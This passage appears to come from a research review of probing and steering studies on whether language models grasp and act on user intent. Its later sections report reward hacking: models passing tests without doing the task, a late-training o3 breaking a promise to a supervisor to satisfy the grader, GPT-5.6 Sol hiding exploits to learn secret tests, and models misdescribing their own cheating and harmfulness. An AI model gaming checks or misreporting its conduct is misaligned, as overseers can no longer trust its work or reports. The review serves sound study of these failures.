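But the activations might have contained only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned in training to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to predict, from the old activations, where the same programs would take the robot under the new rules. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new rules should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. The score fell to 76.7 when left and right changed places, and to 66.7 when the commands changed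 more drastically (for example, `turnRight` moved the robot forward).

The larger drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the drastic rules make four of the five commands turn the robot instead of two, so its direction may be harder to follow whatever the activations contain. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but it lowered the score by only about 2 points. One would expect a small drop even if the model represented the robot's position, since a probe could often get the new path by reflecting the old one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model did some of the interpreting itself, but it doesn't show how much. It also counts against Bender and Koller's view that a learner would need special equipment to use tests, because this model had none.

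Representing what a program does is still different from representing what its author wanted. A computer generated these programs at random, so no author's intent lay behind them, and every program in the training data did exactly what the examples before it required. A model that traced `last_three` perfectly would represent a list of two items. To represent the author's likely intent as well, it would also have to represent, in some form, the missing third item and the mismatch between the intended list and the actual one.

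Jin and Rinard also found that probes could partly predict the effects of commands the model had not yet written, which they suggest points to "a notion of intent during generation". This intent would be the model's plan for its own program rather than its interpretation of someone else's intent.

### Representing what a sender wants

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for something closer to intent. In the main experiment, the sender of each message shares something they made and wants the model either to recognise it as an achievement or to evaluate it critically. In one pair, the first message starts with the sender saying they are proud of this one, the second starts by asking the model to be blunt about the flaws, and both end with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent, and read the activations at the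 end of each message, just before the model would reply.

The probes learned from seven pairs of wordings and then classified messages that used the eighth. A classifier that counted words got 48% right, no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, the probe got 74% at the sixth of the network's 36 layers (the successive steps that process text) and 100% at the 24th. At these layers, probes trained on shuffled labels never got more than 61%. Probes reached 100% on all six open models in the main comparison, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters. They also reached 99% on versions of two of the models that had only been pretrained, which fits Andreas's claim that predicting text leads a model to infer something about the text's author.

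Counting words is a weak baseline, though, because it treats "be blunt" and "hear the flaws" as unrelated. Any model that has learned what the words mean can connect them. The senders who want criticism say so, and the others at least say that they are proud, so the probe may show little more than that the model represents the literal meaning of the messages.

A second set of messages is more relevant because the sender never states the preference. Someone who says the object is a birthday present for their mother presumably wants to hear something nice about it, while someone putting it in a portfolio would rather know what is wrong with it. Probes were 87% to 95% accurate on these messages, compared with 65% for counting words. But birthdays are also a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% on Qwen2.5-3B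 and only 63% on Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%. This is some evidence that the models inferred the unstated preference, but tone probably contributed to the higher figures.

Kwon next asked whether the models acted on the wish for recognition, and counted a reply as honouring it if the reply offered no feedback. Qwen2.5-3B did this 65% of the time. In other cases it congratulated nobody and offered, for example, to read the sender's short story and comment on it. Kwon then steered each model by adding a direction taken from a probe. These are the percentages of replies that honoured the wish:

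| Model | Default | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

In the first three models, what a probe could read differed clearly from what the model did. The others mostly followed the wish already. Kwon concludes that models usually understand what the sender means, but that whether they act on it depends on the model.

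That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, partly because even the models with a gap used the information, though not reliably enough. By default, the two smaller Qwen models offered feedback to nearly four-fifths of the senders who had asked for it, but to 35% to 40% of those who wanted recognition.

The steering doesn't show that the models began to act on the intent they represented, either. It pushed them towards recognition whoever was writing. When Kwon applied it to senders who had asked for blunt criticism, the share who got any feedback fell to 7% and 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, though Llama still gave feedback to 42%. A model that had started to act on each sender's wish would have kept criticising the work of these senders. Kwon replies that the steering direction is almost unrelated to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. That may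 be right about what the direction encodes, but its main effect in the Qwen models was to suppress feedback.

The comparison with random changes is also close. Kwon steered the replies to 24 messages towards evaluation and then towards recognition, and counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards evaluation. For Qwen2.5-3B the difference was 14 replies. Most of the 48 random directions of the same size had little effect, but the largest difference was 13. For Llama, a random direction did as well as the real one when replies were short. When steered replies from Qwen2.5-3B ran to 100 tokens instead of 45, the number that offered feedback rose from 3 to 17 of the 24, so the 98% figure applies to how replies begin.

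Steering at the 24th layer, where the probe was perfect, had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B, and Kwon had to search for a layer where it worked. For four of the six models, this search used the same messages as the final test, but the effect also appeared with new objects in the two models where Kwon checked. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its models are small by current standards. The complete pattern appeared in only one other contrast, between wanting to vent and wanting a solution. When the sender only implied whether they wanted support or help, probes were 71% to 86% accurate, but steering did no better than random changes.

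Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised how often it followed the sender's wishes from 65% to 93%, a simple result that may be the most useful in practice. Telling it instead to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate to 45%, perhaps because the model took this as encouragement to help.

### Knowing the situation and acting on it

SimpleToM, a 2024 test that Kwon cites, showed a similar gap with characters in stories. It showed that models could be better at inferring a character's state of mind than at using what they inferred.

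Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied what an agent knows about its own situation. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key in a small maze and get through a locked door. Using probes, they estimated how likely the model took each possible state $s$ to be, which they write as $\hat{q}(s)$. From its moves, they estimated the value $g$ that it placed on each state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the cost of not acting on its beliefs is

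$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

$R$ compares the best available move, given those beliefs, with the move the model made. On average, it was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason in writing first. The probes were less certain of the model's position after it had reasoned, so reasoning seems to have helped it use the information it had rather than gain more. However, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. The high value of $R$ before reasoning may therefore partly reflect a poor estimate of the model's goal.

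Okcu and colleagues give three cases in which the model correctly answered a separate question about whether a wall blocked its way, yet selected a move into that wall. Pasting in written reasoning from a different decision changed the model's moves much more than editing its activations did, even where probes could read those activations very accurately.

### Requests that have too little effect

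A stated request can also influence a model without determining what it writes. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Intent†Coding*, measured this by running a model twice at every token, once normally and once with the request hidden. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a function that reports whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers. It sensibly began by rejecting odd totals. It then had to choose where a loop through the possible numbers should start, and 2 would have been right:

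| Starting number | Score with the request hidden | Score with the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.359 |

The request moved both scores in the right direction, but not far enough, so the model still wrote 1. Fang and colleagues propose adding the difference between the two runs again, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the score for 2 becomes $0.359 + 0.117 = 0.476$ and the score for 1 becomes $0.407 - 0.012 = 0.395$, so the model would write 2. Their method tries several strengths and combines the results.

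They tested it on simple requests with up to four constraints, such as a list of a given length whose numbers are all above some value. DeepSeek-Coder satisfied 93% of the requests with two constraints but only 23% of those with four. If it had missed each constraint independently and with equal probability, it would have satisfied about 86% of the requests with four, so the constraints seem to have interfered with one another. Amplifying the request raised its score from 23% to 39%, and raised the scores of two other models from 31% to 53% and from 46% to 65%.

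"Intent" in this study means constraints the user spelled out, so the models had little to infer. The improvement shows that the models' token scores contained some information about the request that ordinary generation didn't use. It doesn't show that the models fully understood the request, since most of DeepSeek-Coder's programs still failed, and a constraint could also have a weak influence on the output because the model poorly understood what it required. These are older models with about 7 billion parameters. Users of current coding agents complain most often about broken constraints, but their logs don't show whether the cause is the same.

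### Models that pursue the score instead

When post-training rewards a model for completing tasks, an automatic grader scores its work. The model may learn to exploit the grader, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. If the model internally represents that nobody wanted this, it has interpreted the request correctly but has not acted on that interpretation.

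It is hard to tell whether a model is following the user or the grader, because the same behavior usually satisfies both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

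For a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version therefore acted on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that its developers wanted the opposite, and it often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. Neither version was released, and both came from a training run that left out safety training. The documents also stated everyone's preferences outright, so the experiment did not test how well the models could infer them.

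Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic research on Claude Fable 5, in which probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to game from those that were not. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Probes could read this information and the model used it, but it was about the grader, not what a user wanted.

Gaming also occurs in tests of finished models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about a task's secret tests.

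### Answers given afterwards

A model that games a test may say, when asked, that the user would not have wanted this. It may have known that while writing the code. Or it may have realized it only when the question prompted it to reread and judge its work, as people often notice a problem in their own work only when a colleague asks about it.

A model's account of its own conduct is poor evidence. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a coding model that had learned to cheat could still identify its methods as reward hacks, but it falsely described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04. The models also described themselves as less harmful than they were. Predicting one's behaviour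 is different from judging a particular act, but both results give reason to doubt what models say about themselves.

A simple control would be to show a fresh copy of the model the record of the work and say that somebody else did it. If the copy objects just as readily, the original answer shows only that the model can recognise the conflict with the user's wishes, not that it had done so when it acted.

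The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports written reasoning in which models state the rules of a game, reject the legitimate options and then cheat. It also argues that the cheating must be deliberate because models that cheat once nearly always cheat again, but a model may repeat a move just because the move is already in its context. Written reasoning isn't conclusive either, since Højmark and colleagues warn that it often doesn't match the final action and that models can act on beliefs they never mention.

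Researchers could instead train a probe on ordinary tasks to predict whether a piece of work is what the user wanted, then apply it just before a model games a test. Suppose the probe indicated that the work was not wanted, and strengthening that signal stopped the model from gaming the test while random changes to its activations did not. The model then probably knew at the time that the user did not want the work, and failed to act on that knowledge. If the signal appeared only after somebody asked the model about the work, the model more likely made the judgement afterwards.
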